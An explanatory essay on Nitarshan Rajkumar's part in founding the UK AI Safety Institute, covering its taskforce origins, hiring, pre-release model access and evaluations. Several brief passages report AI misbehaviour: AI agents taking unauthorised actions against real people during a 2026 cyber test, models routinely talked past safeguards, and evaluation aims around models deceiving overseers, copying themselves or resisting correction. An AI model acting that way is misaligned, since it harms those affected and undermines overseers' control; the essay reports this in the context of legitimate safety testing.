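# Nitarshan Rajkumar and the founding of the UK AI Safety Institute

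## Rajkumar's part in creating the institute

Nitarshan Rajkumar is an AI researcher who interrupted his PhD at the University of Cambridge to advise the British technology secretary, and who helped set up the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI). Two biographies describe him as a co-founder of the institute. AISI opened in November 2023, and the government described it as the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, and AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He has said little in public about his time in government, so any account has to rely on his colleagues and on official papers, which seldom mention him.

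AISI works on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023 that meant systems like GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), acknowledged that people disputed the term and left room in the remit for narrower systems that could do serious harm. It also described the gap AISI was meant to fill in evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could check the results.

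Rajkumar worked in the ministry that published that paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created DSIT in February 2023, with Michelle Donelan as secretary of state. (The Burnham government decided in July 2026 to close it, as Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) reported.) A small DSIT team, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce, became AISI during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

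### His route into government

Rajkumar took a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada and worked as a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco. He then did research at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and took a master's degree at the University of Montreal. These details come from *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biography of him for a later visiting fellowship at Oxford.

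Rajkumar described his research on his page at Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. He wrote that his work at Mila included measuring the capabilities of large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. AISI's staff would later do close to the same work. His PhD was about how deep learning works, "especially at scale". He also mentioned an interest in "policy considerations for the responsible development of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), which is a rare first-person hint of why a machine learning student might go to work for a minister.

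Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, wrote in its first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), that Donelan had recruited Rajkumar, who paused his PhD to join DSIT in April 2023. According to the Oxford biography, his title was senior policy adviser to the secretary of state.

### From taskforce to institute

If Hogarth is right about the month Rajkumar started his job, ministers first announced the taskforce shortly before then. They did so in March 2023, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of the UK's foreign and security policy. On 24 April Sunak and Donelan gave the taskforce £100 million.

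Safety was only one part of the plan at that stage. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers spoke mostly of "sovereign" national capability and of using foundation models (large general-purpose models) across the economy. The money would fund infrastructure and public-service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, would advise on the taskforce's development until it had a chair. Rajkumar does not appear in the announcement.

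The emphasis moved over the next two months. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and, after discussing growth, asked them about the dangers. According to Billy Perrigo's reconstruction of the meeting in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), all three agreed to let the taskforce test their models before release.

Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual survey of AI progress since 2018, became chair on 18 June. By then the taskforce's main job for the coming months was safety research before a summit, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth reported to Sunak and to Chloe Smith, who was technology secretary that June in place of Donelan.

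Rajkumar enters the official record at this point, though only in retrospect. DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, and Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. That researcher was Rajkumar, so he was the only person in the department who had done this kind of research during the weeks when ministers turned the taskforce from adoption towards safety. Nobody quoted in these sources has said that he caused the change. A plainer explanation is that the Prime Minister was already pressing the companies about risk and Clifford was already advising him on the taskforce.

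Hogarth's report came out on 7 September, the day the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. He announced an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, with Clifford as vice-chair. He also introduced a growing group of researchers and a director, Ollie Ilott, who was to lead the civil servants. Ilott came from the Prime Minister's private office and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Hogarth brought in academics to help plan the research, including David Krueger of Cambridge, one of Rajkumar's two PhD supervisors. He did not say whether Rajkumar had anything to do with bringing in Krueger. He wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced many of the bold efforts" Britain was making to invest in frontier AI safety, but did not list those efforts.

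Two months later the policy paper made the team permanent. It gave AISI a mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and three functions: evaluations, safety research and the exchange of information between companies, governments and the public. AISI would not be a regulator, and companies would still make the decisions about releasing their models. The two parts of the taskforce's original brief that had dominated the April announcement, finding public-sector uses for AI and building up national capability, went back to DSIT's policy teams. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of annual funding until the end of the decade, so long as AISI could show that it still needed the money.

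Donelan signed the foreword, and the paper names no other author. Rajkumar was her adviser and may well have worked on it. An adviser's drafting normally goes out under the minister's name, so the absence of his name is weak evidence either way, but crediting him with any particular sentence would be a guess. He also does not appear in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which quotes Sunak, Donelan and Hogarth on the new body, along with about twenty supporters from governments, companies and universities.

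### The Bletchley summit

Ministers had told Parliament in September that they wanted the summit to find areas for joint research on AI safety, including model evaluation, and to settle what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. Clifford and Jonathan Black, an official on leave from the civil service, prepared the summit as the Prime Minister's two representatives.

A week after the summit ended, Clifford described its results in *Oral evidence* to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2023). All 28 countries present, including China and the United States, had signed a declaration on what frontier AI is and what risks it carries. They had also agreed to a scientific report on the state of the field, chaired by Bengio. Nine companies had accepted government testing of their next models before release, and South Korea and France would host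 further summits. None of this was legally binding, and Clifford said the companies could in theory walk away from the testing agreement the next day. China took part in the general discussions but not in the session on testing, which the organisers had always intended for like-minded countries.

The taskforce also had to present its work, and its researchers opened each roundtable with early results. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's words suggested a working-class background. Emran Mian, the DSIT official who gave evidence beside Clifford, conceded that much of this work had not yet been peer reviewed.

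Rajkumar later listed the summit among the things he had spent his time in government creating, and the Oxford biography calls him its co-creator. Neither source describes what he did. He might have shaped the agenda, the wording of the declaration, the demonstrations, the guest list, or some combination of these. Clifford told the MPs that when he arrived at DSIT ten weeks earlier he had found an "extraordinary talent base" in AI. That praise presumably covers Rajkumar, but Clifford did not single anyone out. A TIME profile of Clifford credits him with the negotiations.

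### The AI Research Resource

The third item on Rajkumar's list is a set of public supercomputers. AI research depends on "compute", the field's term for processing power, memory and storage on a scale far beyond ordinary machines. Training a large model means adjusting billions of learned numbers over and over. To study a finished model seriously, a researcher may need to fine-tune it (train it further on narrower material to see what it could be made to do) or trace what happens inside it, and both need large numbers of specialised chips. Companies had these chips, but most universities and ministries did not.

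In March 2023 the UK government published the *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice-president at Google. His panel found that the UK had 1.3% of the world's computing capacity in November 2022 and none of the 25 fastest machines. The computing needs of the largest machine learning models had grown ten billion times in a decade. The panel asked for an AI Research Resource by the summer of 2023. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues noted in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review* that several of them had already supported the idea in evidence to the panel, as a way to narrow the gap between academia and industry.

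Hogarth also wanted AI researchers inside government to have the same resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, because otherwise their equipment would limit the tests they could run. As a stopgap, the taskforce worked with Downing Street's data science team, which helped it find computing power for fine-tuning and for research into models' inner workings.

Soon after the review, that spring's budget set aside a combined total of about £900 million for a new supercomputer and the AI Research Resource. In September the government chose Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol, for the resource. By the summit it was describing a £300 million network that also included Dawn, a computer in Cambridge, and would raise the country's AI computing capacity thirtyfold. AISI got priority access. The programme continued under the next government, and techUK, the industry association, reported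 that in 2025 ministers set out plans to spend over £1 billion to make it twenty times larger by 2030.

The Oxford text says Rajkumar co-created the country's "supercomputing programme", while SCAI's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* (2025), a note for a conference in Singapore, says he "helped establish" it. The more modest version fits the chronology better, because Ghahramani's panel had published its recommendation before April 2023 and the remaining work was to get the machines built.

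### Sixteen months or two years

That argument assumes that Rajkumar arrived in April 2023, which doesn't match his own account. When he announced his departure on X in August 2024, he wrote of "two years" spent creating the institute, the summit and the research resource, but only sixteen months had passed since April 2023.

The only clue to when Rajkumar joined the government is in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, which describes him as an adviser to the tech department "and its predecessor" over two years. DSIT dates from February 2023, so he was in government before then if he advised its predecessor. He may have started in some capacity in the second half of 2022, possibly alongside his PhD, and moved to DSIT full-time in April 2023, when he paused the PhD. Both accounts would then be right. Alternatively, the two years may be rounded up. Clifford's farewell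 message mentions progress "over the last 18 months", but this does not help much because he was describing the country's progress, not Rajkumar's employment.

The conflict over when Rajkumar became an adviser is unresolved, and it affects how much credit he should get. The government launched Ghahramani's review in June 2022. Rajkumar could have contributed to the review and to the first thinking about the taskforce if he started that autumn, but he inherited both ideas if he started in April 2023.

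### The title of co-founder

The civil service does not appoint co-founders. The taskforce was part of DSIT, whose permanent secretary answered for its spending and whose ministers answered to Parliament. Sunak used his authority to obtain the companies' promises, call the summit and make the taskforce permanent. Donelan hired Rajkumar and presented the policy paper to Parliament. Hogarth assembled the researchers and the advisory board, and Ilott ran the civil service operation around them. Clifford's claim overlaps most with Rajkumar's, since the TIME profile credits Clifford with helping to design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, when Rajkumar, by Hogarth's dating, was settling into his new job. How the two divided the work is unknown.

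The biographies are weak evidence compared with these names. People usually write their own biographies, or at least approve them, and the two that use the word "co-founded" are nearly identical. UKTN's headline uses "co-creator", but the article uses the looser phrase "one of the founding members".

Hogarth's testimony is better. He wrote the first part in September 2023, while the work was going on, and included a detail he had no need to invent, that the whole department had one researcher. He did have a reason to be warm, since the progress report was also a recruitment notice, and "We need more Nitarshans!" comes shortly before an invitation to apply. In August 2024 he repeated, almost word for word, his sentence about what a hardworking technical expert can accomplish in public service, so the second tribute counts for less than it seems to. But he also added that Rajkumar had done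 "an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen", which ties Rajkumar to the institute itself and comes from its chair. Clifford wrote that "few people deserve more credit" for the growth of the state's capacity in AI. Farewell messages are usually generous, but Clifford could have claimed this credit himself.

On this evidence, it is fair to call Rajkumar a "co-founder" in the sense start-ups use the word, because he was there before the organisation had a name and the others thought they could not have done without his work. Calling him the institute's architect would overstate his role. Neither Hogarth nor Clifford linked him to a particular decision when praising him, and at least three other people were more closely connected with the largest decision, which was to turn a taskforce for adopting AI into a body for testing it.

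## The case for technical staff in government, and how they were hired

A body that tests AI models needs people who know how to test them, and in June 2023 Rajkumar was the only such person at DSIT. Hogarth described this as a lack of "state capacity". On the technical side, state capacity is a government's ability to examine AI systems with its own staff, computers and access, without relying on what companies tell it. Building that capacity meant hiring some of the most sought-after people in the technology industry on civil service terms.

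### The argument

Hogarth made the basic argument in September 2023, in the Frontier AI Taskforce report that also introduced Rajkumar. A system that writes software nearly as well as a person could make cyberattacks easier, and one that gets better at modelling biology could help someone build a weapon. How serious these dangers are depends on what a given model can do, so somebody has to test it. Ilott and Jade Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, put it more bluntly in *Our First Year* (2024), writing that if people feared a model might resist human control or manipulate populations, "then let's measure that risk".

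Developers know their models best, but Hogarth objected that having them do the measuring would leave them "marking their own homework". Sunak was still using the phrase in an interview for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The objection applies even if the developers are honest. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became a research director at AISI and later its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that most people at the companies mean well, but that the market constantly pushes them to put speed ahead of caution.

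The argument so far supports testing by outsiders, but a government could buy those evaluations from a contractor or a non-profit instead of having civil servants do them.

Even when the government hires contractors, someone in government still has to judge their work. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argued that states need credible evaluations from outside the companies, and that AI safety institutes have a unique role as a "bridge" between scientific assessment and policy. Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in May 2023 that AI was so complicated that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth thought society would not cope with the pace of change if that stayed true. Leung wanted the experts inside the state for the sake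 of legitimacy. She told TIME that decisions about this technology should rest with a body that represents the public, and that there aren't really any apart from governments. In *Britain sets AI safety standards*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Marta Granados Hernández added that state institutes can use national security information that the companies don't have. Someone who knows what makes a biological weapon hard to build can better judge whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous.

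Technical staff already in government can also give advice quickly. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he was preparing to leave, Irving recalled that in his first days officials wanted him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that 16 AI companies made in May 2024. A department would have struggled to hire a consultant in time. Irving said that much of this influence happens behind the scenes, which may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

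Hiring technical experts doesn't in itself give a government the power to act on what they find. AISI can't block a model, and Ilott and Leung claimed only that its tests give governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". On this view, governments need technical staff to make that decision, but having them is not enough. Even so, few governments had hired them. Clifford told the policy newsletter ChinaTalk that he was most surprised by how much of an outlier the UK was in starting to build this capacity.

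### What Rajkumar has said

Rajkumar seems never to have made this argument in public under his own name, as no talk, interview or essay by him on the subject has come to light. His only known statement about his time in government is a farewell post from August 2024, quoted by UKTN. He called the work "an honour and a privilege", wrote that there was "lots left to do", and promised to keep working on "advancing global progress in AI", but gave no reason why a government should employ researchers. The phrase "state capacity" in the UKTN article is Clifford's.

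The papers he co-wrote come closer, though he is not the lead author of any of the four discussed here. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should anticipate harms instead of reacting to them. It is about systems that work out for themselves how to reach a goal, plan far ahead, and act without a person in between. The paper has 22 authors, and a note lists Rajkumar among those who made major contributions to the writing. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later defended AISI in similar terms, saying in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that it let the government understand systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". The idea was common by then, so the resemblance doesn't show that it came from Rajkumar.

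A paper from March 2023 has only three authors, and his share of it is presumably larger. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, started from the fact that private companies dominate the development of the most capable models and the public has no say. They proposed a national data trust, in a country such as the US or the UK, which would

- collect training data from the internet and from paid annotators,
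- license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and
- check that developers who signed up had trained on nothing else.

The trust would have been a much more forceful public body than AISI, which Rajkumar went on to help create. The trust would have controlled something the companies needed, while AISI has to ask them for access. Rajkumar joined DSIT the following month, by Hogarth's dating. He has not said whether he had changed his mind about what was needed or simply took the job on offer.

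Two more papers came out while he was a government adviser, and both list him under Cambridge. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) says regulators may need to know where, how and by whom AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) are used. It also warns that tests before release don't account for what users do afterwards, when they train a model further or connect it to other software. This is a limitation of AISI's best-known work, and Hogarth accepted much the same point in May 2024, when he wrote that many risks would come from the setting in which people use a model.

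*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) gives the most direct statement of the problem AISI was set up to solve, which is that decision-makers often have too little information to see where they should intervene or to judge which measures would work. The paper has 33 authors, and a note on its first page warns that authorship does not mean endorsing all of it, so it does not necessarily represent Rajkumar's own views. Hogarth, Leung and Irving made the fuller case for state technical capacity.

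### Hiring under civil service rules

Hogarth described the taskforce as a start-up inside government, which fit its pace better than its legal position. The Treasury applied the same spending controls to it as to the rest of DSIT. Its recruits had to follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy and, when they left, the usual rules on the jobs former officials may take.

Hogarth could choose whom to approach and what terms to offer. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post, which must have made the job easier to accept. The first researchers had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profit safety groups. Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, joined in October 2023. Irving agreed to leave DeepMind that December and started in April 2024.

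Career officials worked beside them. Nate Burnikell, the taskforce's head of safety, had entered the civil service through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds and had worked on the COVID-19 response and on housing Ukrainian refugees, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. He later led AISI's research and evaluation teams.

With a summit eight weeks away, the taskforce also brought in outside experts. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves, agreed to help assess risks just beyond the current frontier. The security firm Trail of Bits took on cyber risks. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to design tests of social effects. These arrangements were quick to make but temporary, so they added less to the state's own capacity than one might expect from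 the list of names. The pool of experts was also small. ARC Evals had already worked for two of the companies, and Heidy Khlaaf, who headed the Trail of Bits project, had led the safety evaluation of an OpenAI model while working at OpenAI.

Three of the advisory board's seven initial members held national security posts: the director of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser Matt Collins, and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Hogarth explained that several of the risks fell within their field. The other members included Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising doctor.

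AISI has since standardised its hiring procedure. Technical applicants take coding tests and have two to four interviews, and AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Staff receive a base salary and what the civil service calls a "technical talent allowance", which brings the total nearer to market rates. AISI says it also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension. Security vetting is harder to speed up. The standard clearance usually requires two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest requires ten, so a researcher who has just moved from San Francisco can start work but may have to wait to join the most sensitive projects.

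### Counting the staff and the money

Hogarth's first measure of progress was researchers' combined experience. In June 2023, DSIT had only Rajkumar's three years. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years between them. Hogarth called this an increase of an order of magnitude, though it is closer to seventeenfold, and he qualified the claim with "if this is our metric".

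Total years of experience is not a good metric. Fifty years could mean ten people with five years each or fifty people with one. It counts a year spent training a leading model the same as a year spent writing about one, and in a field that changes this quickly, some of the experience will be out of date. Starting from one person makes any growth look dramatic, and the baseline left out everyone outside DSIT, including Downing Street's data scientists. The metric also doesn't show whether the team had the access and equipment to use its skills. TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI, which by then had a much larger staff, still lacked the expertise and infrastructure to examine model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

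In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* in May 2024, Hogarth reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers. By 1 March 2026 it had roughly 100 technical experts, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. In May, The New York Times gave the same number for all employees, probably confusing the two categories. In November 2026 the institute put its technical staff at over 100, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams. Growth has evidently slowed since the first two years, unless "over 100" means well over 100.

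The taskforce began with £100 million in April 2023. AISI now reports funding of £66 million per financial year, priority use of public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, and over £15 million in grants for outside researchers. The £100 million was a starting sum for a broader programme and the £66 million is annual, so the lower figure isn't a cut. The New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million, without giving a period, compared with about $10 million for the American counterpart this year.

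### Pay, turnover and conflicts of interest

AISI pays staff other than senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, which is a lot for the civil service. Even so, The New York Times found that many of them had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Perrigo wrote in a 2024 profile for TIME that Leung took a big pay cut. Public-sector norms probably explain the ceiling more than a shortage of money does, since a hundred people on £145,000 would cost £14.5 million before pensions and other overheads, less than a quarter of the annual budget.

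Those who joined say the job had rewards besides salary. Irving reasoned that technical work close to policy was even shorter of senior people than safety research in general, and all but one of the people he consulted told him to choose AISI. He was also relieved to do work that did not speed up AI development. His account appeared on AISI's website above an invitation to apply, and the site has no accounts from people who declined because of the salary. Still, AISI did attract the kind of people it wanted.

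Keeping technical staff is harder than hiring them. Some employees call the job a "tour of duty", and Rajkumar left after at most two years. AISI now lists both Gal and Irving as former leaders. Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI official at GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026, and by November Henry de Zoete, the Prime Minister's former AI adviser, was director. Irving left for family reasons, to move back to California and start a non-profit. He praised AISI's "deep bench" while asking experienced researchers to take over his job. He remains an adviser, and AISI has since hired a research director, Pawan Mudigonda, from Google DeepMind. Burnikell, Leung and Hogarth are still there, so AISI has more continuity than the departures alone suggest.

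Recruiting from industry also creates conflicts of interest. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, and sold his stake after he joined. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 there was talk of a $900 billion valuation. Selling shares addresses the most obvious conflict, but not friendships with former colleagues or the hope of a later job at a laboratory. The rules on outside appointments apply only once someone leaves.

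### The institute's place in government

Herbie Bradley, who co-wrote the data trust paper with Rajkumar and helped set up AISI, told CEPA that it succeeded because it obtained "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding", and talented people. Political will is the least secure of these. Sunak, AISI's main sponsor, lost the general election in July 2024. That November, Ilott and Leung welcomed the Labour government's plan to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they thought would give it the power and independence it needed. AISI still had no regulatory powers in May 2026.

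AISI had nonetheless survived a change of governing party, and Irving thought it had become easier to work there. In his experience, results earned AISI more freedom to do things differently, which helped it produce further results. This is a fair reply to the worry about political patronage, as long as the results continue and ministers care about them.

A third prime minister, Andy Burnham, took office in July 2026. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) urged him to treat AISI as a national asset, arguing that early access to the leading models helps both security and growth. The next day, 24 July, Burnham announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, would chair it, and Narayan would lead it and attend Cabinet. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at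 the heart of government*, the taskforce would be in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and responsibility for AISI "will move" there as well.

The announcement placed AISI beside the new taskforce but did not merge the two, which have different jobs. Vallance's team is to direct the national AI strategy and spread the use of AI through public services, much as the 2023 taskforce was meant to do before Sunak turned it towards safety. Being near the Prime Minister should help AISI's warnings reach him, but it also leaves AISI more exposed if he loses interest and puts it in an office whose other AI unit exists to promote adoption.

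It is unclear whether the transfer has happened. In November 2026 AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT, which the government had decided in July to close. The same page listed Leung's new role as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, so someone had updated it since the announcement.

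## Access to unreleased models and the choice of research

Testing is most useful before a company releases a model, while there is still time to fix the problems testers find. No British law requires companies to give outside bodies this pre-deployment access. It depends on a promise that Sunak obtained in May 2023 and on whatever each company has agreed to since.

### The 2023 access deal

Sunak announced the promise at a technology conference in London that June, about three weeks after meeting Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He said the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". TIME reported that his officials had negotiated this wording but not the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the companies had promised.

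The government asked for the model weights. The companies would not consider it, because weights are their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and once one government had them, others would ask, including undemocratic ones. The government dropped the request when it became clear that a chat interface was enough for the tests it planned, and officials privately admitted that they should never have asked. They also decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them and risking the access the government already had.

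The tests would run on the companies' own computers, where employees could in principle watch. Some researchers worried that a company that saw the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would not type classified information into the models.

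No published account mentions Rajkumar taking part in these negotiations. He was advising Donelan at DSIT, and TIME reports that the negotiating was done in Downing Street.

### What each kind of access allows

A tester who holds the weights can run the model on a government computer secure enough for secrets and ask it directly about nuclear weapons or a dangerous pathogen. The tester can also retrain the model or study its internal calculations without the company watching. The drawbacks are that the weights could be stolen and that the work requires skills AISI lacked in early 2025. Irving told TIME that AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed the weights.

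Testers using an interface see only the model's inputs and outputs. They can ask questions, try to talk the model out of its safeguards, or connect it to software and give it a task, but they learn little about why it behaved as it did. They also have to approach secret subjects indirectly. Irving's example was to ask about a harmless virus, because a model that can give detailed experimental advice about that virus can do the same for a dangerous one. This reasoning seems right for general laboratory skill, but asking about the harmless virus is a weaker test of whether the model knows facts that matter only for the dangerous one.

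When a model refuses a question, testers can't tell whether it could have answered unless the company turns the refusals off. AISI tested the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that AISI seemed to have had only "maximally shallow access", since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

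AISI has gained more access since then. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, including non-public versions, as well as internal security information and data from the classifiers that screen for misuse (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). By 2026, AISI was able to get developers to switch off their cyber filters completely.

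This deeper access brought a new danger. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, AISI was running a cyber test in July 2026 with filters off and internet access on when some of the AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. It shut down the test, published an account of the incident, and said it would restrict internet access and monitor tests as they ran.

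### What AISI chose to study

In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave AISI three functions, of which evaluations came first. The department added research because tests might never be able to measure some risks, and it wanted AISI to focus its research on work that companies and universities could not or did not do. It included information sharing because competition law and commercial secrecy limit what AI companies can tell one another, and it thought AISI could act as a trusted intermediary for voluntary exchanges.

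AISI would not be a regulator, and the department wrote that an evaluation would not be a pass/fail test or a declaration that any system was safe. This probably made it easier for companies to give AISI access to their models, since the models could not fail.

The paper listed four subjects for the first evaluations and gave a reason for each:

- Misuse, because a more capable model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, build a chemical or biological weapon, or run a disinformation campaign.
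- Effects on society, such as manipulation, discrimination and loss of privacy, because AI was already causing harm that would probably grow as more people used it. Some of this testing would have to wait until after release.
- Safeguards, because the existing ones could not stop a determined person.
- Loss of control, because models might unexpectedly become able to deceive the people overseeing them, copy themselves or resist correction.

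No source credits Rajkumar with choosing these subjects, which follow fairly directly from what ministers were already worried about before the summit.

The four required different kinds of work. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explained that where companies agree on a danger and already have defences, as with biological misuse, AISI can simply try to break those defences. People disagree widely about whether loss of control is plausible at all. When AISI began research on controlling untrustworthy models, no developer had defences against them, so its researchers had to simulate some and attack those.

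### A joint test in 2024

AISI began testing unreleased models around the start of 2024. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, and two of TIME's sources said the testers found no significant new risks in it. By November 2024 AISI had evaluated 16 models, but TIME could identify only three leading models that AISI had tested before launch. Much of AISI's early work was therefore on models that anyone could already use.

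The best-documented early case is from the autumn of 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rajkumar had already left government. The American institute was housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* states that the two institutes had access for a "limited period" but does not give the number of days. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and then its safeguards.

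According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first tried the tests on practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They corrected the prompts and software, ran the full set of tasks, and reviewed the results. For many tasks the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and the available tools, the model reasoned in writing and proposed a command, and the software ran that command on an isolated virtual machine. The software then added the result to the next prompt, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

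AISI set 47 hacking challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 private. In each, the model had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a target system. Experts graded the challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts.

| Level of challenge | Number of challenges | Upgraded Sonnet | Earlier Sonnet | GPT-4o |
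|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 29 | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| Cybersecurity apprentice (1–3 years' experience) | 14 | 36% | 29% | 0% |

The gap between 36% and 29% is one challenge out of 14, so the apprentice results don't establish that the upgrade made the model a better hacker. AISI learned more by helping the model when it got stuck. On one apprentice-level challenge, testers supplied the correct strategy and part of the code, and the model still couldn't write a working attack. This failure is better evidence of a real limit than a low score, which may only reflect a poor prompt.

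In other tests, the upgraded model solved 66% of AISI's software engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the best comparison model, and 47% of its general reasoning tasks, compared with 35%. AISI found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards it tested.

The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release on 22 October and published the report on 19 November. AISI did not publish its biology results, so the public saw only the American ones. NIST did not record any changes Anthropic made in response. The institutes warned against treating the results as a sign that the model was safe to release, partly because users would have far longer than the testers to find better techniques.

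### Inspect

The Americans ran their own hacking challenges on Inspect, software that AISI wrote and released as open source in the spring of 2024. Inspect sends prompts to a model, carries on multi-turn conversations, lets the model use tools, and can have a second model grade the answers. Laboratories that use it don't have to write this code themselves, and they can run the same test in the same way.

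Hogarth presented the release as a way for governments, companies and universities to coordinate, none of which could require the others to adopt a common method. That November AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations, and Ilott and Leung reported that other governments and some leading developers were using the software. AISI has since published related tools, including one for isolating agents while they work and another for analysing their long transcripts.

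Open software makes AISI's methods easier to check, but not necessarily its results. Outsiders can rerun the public challenges but not the 32 private ones. AISI has good reasons to keep those private, since a later model may be trained on a challenge that appears online and score well from memory.

### The change of name

Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, argued in Opinio Juris that AISI looked "only" at security risks after it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In its public materials, AISI had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references to unequal outcomes and individual welfare. She added that the technology secretary at the time had questioned whether AISI's staff should be assessing bias, discrimination or freedom of expression.

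She is right about the wording, but the research didn't narrow as much as the name suggests. The founding paper defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack. An institute confined to that would have had little reason to study whether chatbots mislead voters, how they persuade people, or why they flatter users. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its posts, includes all three after the renaming, along with new work on criminal misuse and a good deal on loss of control. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 grants from a fund that had reached £27 million. The grants are for alignment research, which is about getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

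The charge is strongest on bias and discrimination. The founding paper included both among its priorities, and at Bletchley the taskforce demonstrated class bias in a model, but neither subject appears in the title of any post since the renaming. Both are also absent from the earlier titles on the list, so AISI may have dropped the subject before ministers changed the name.

### A test in 2026

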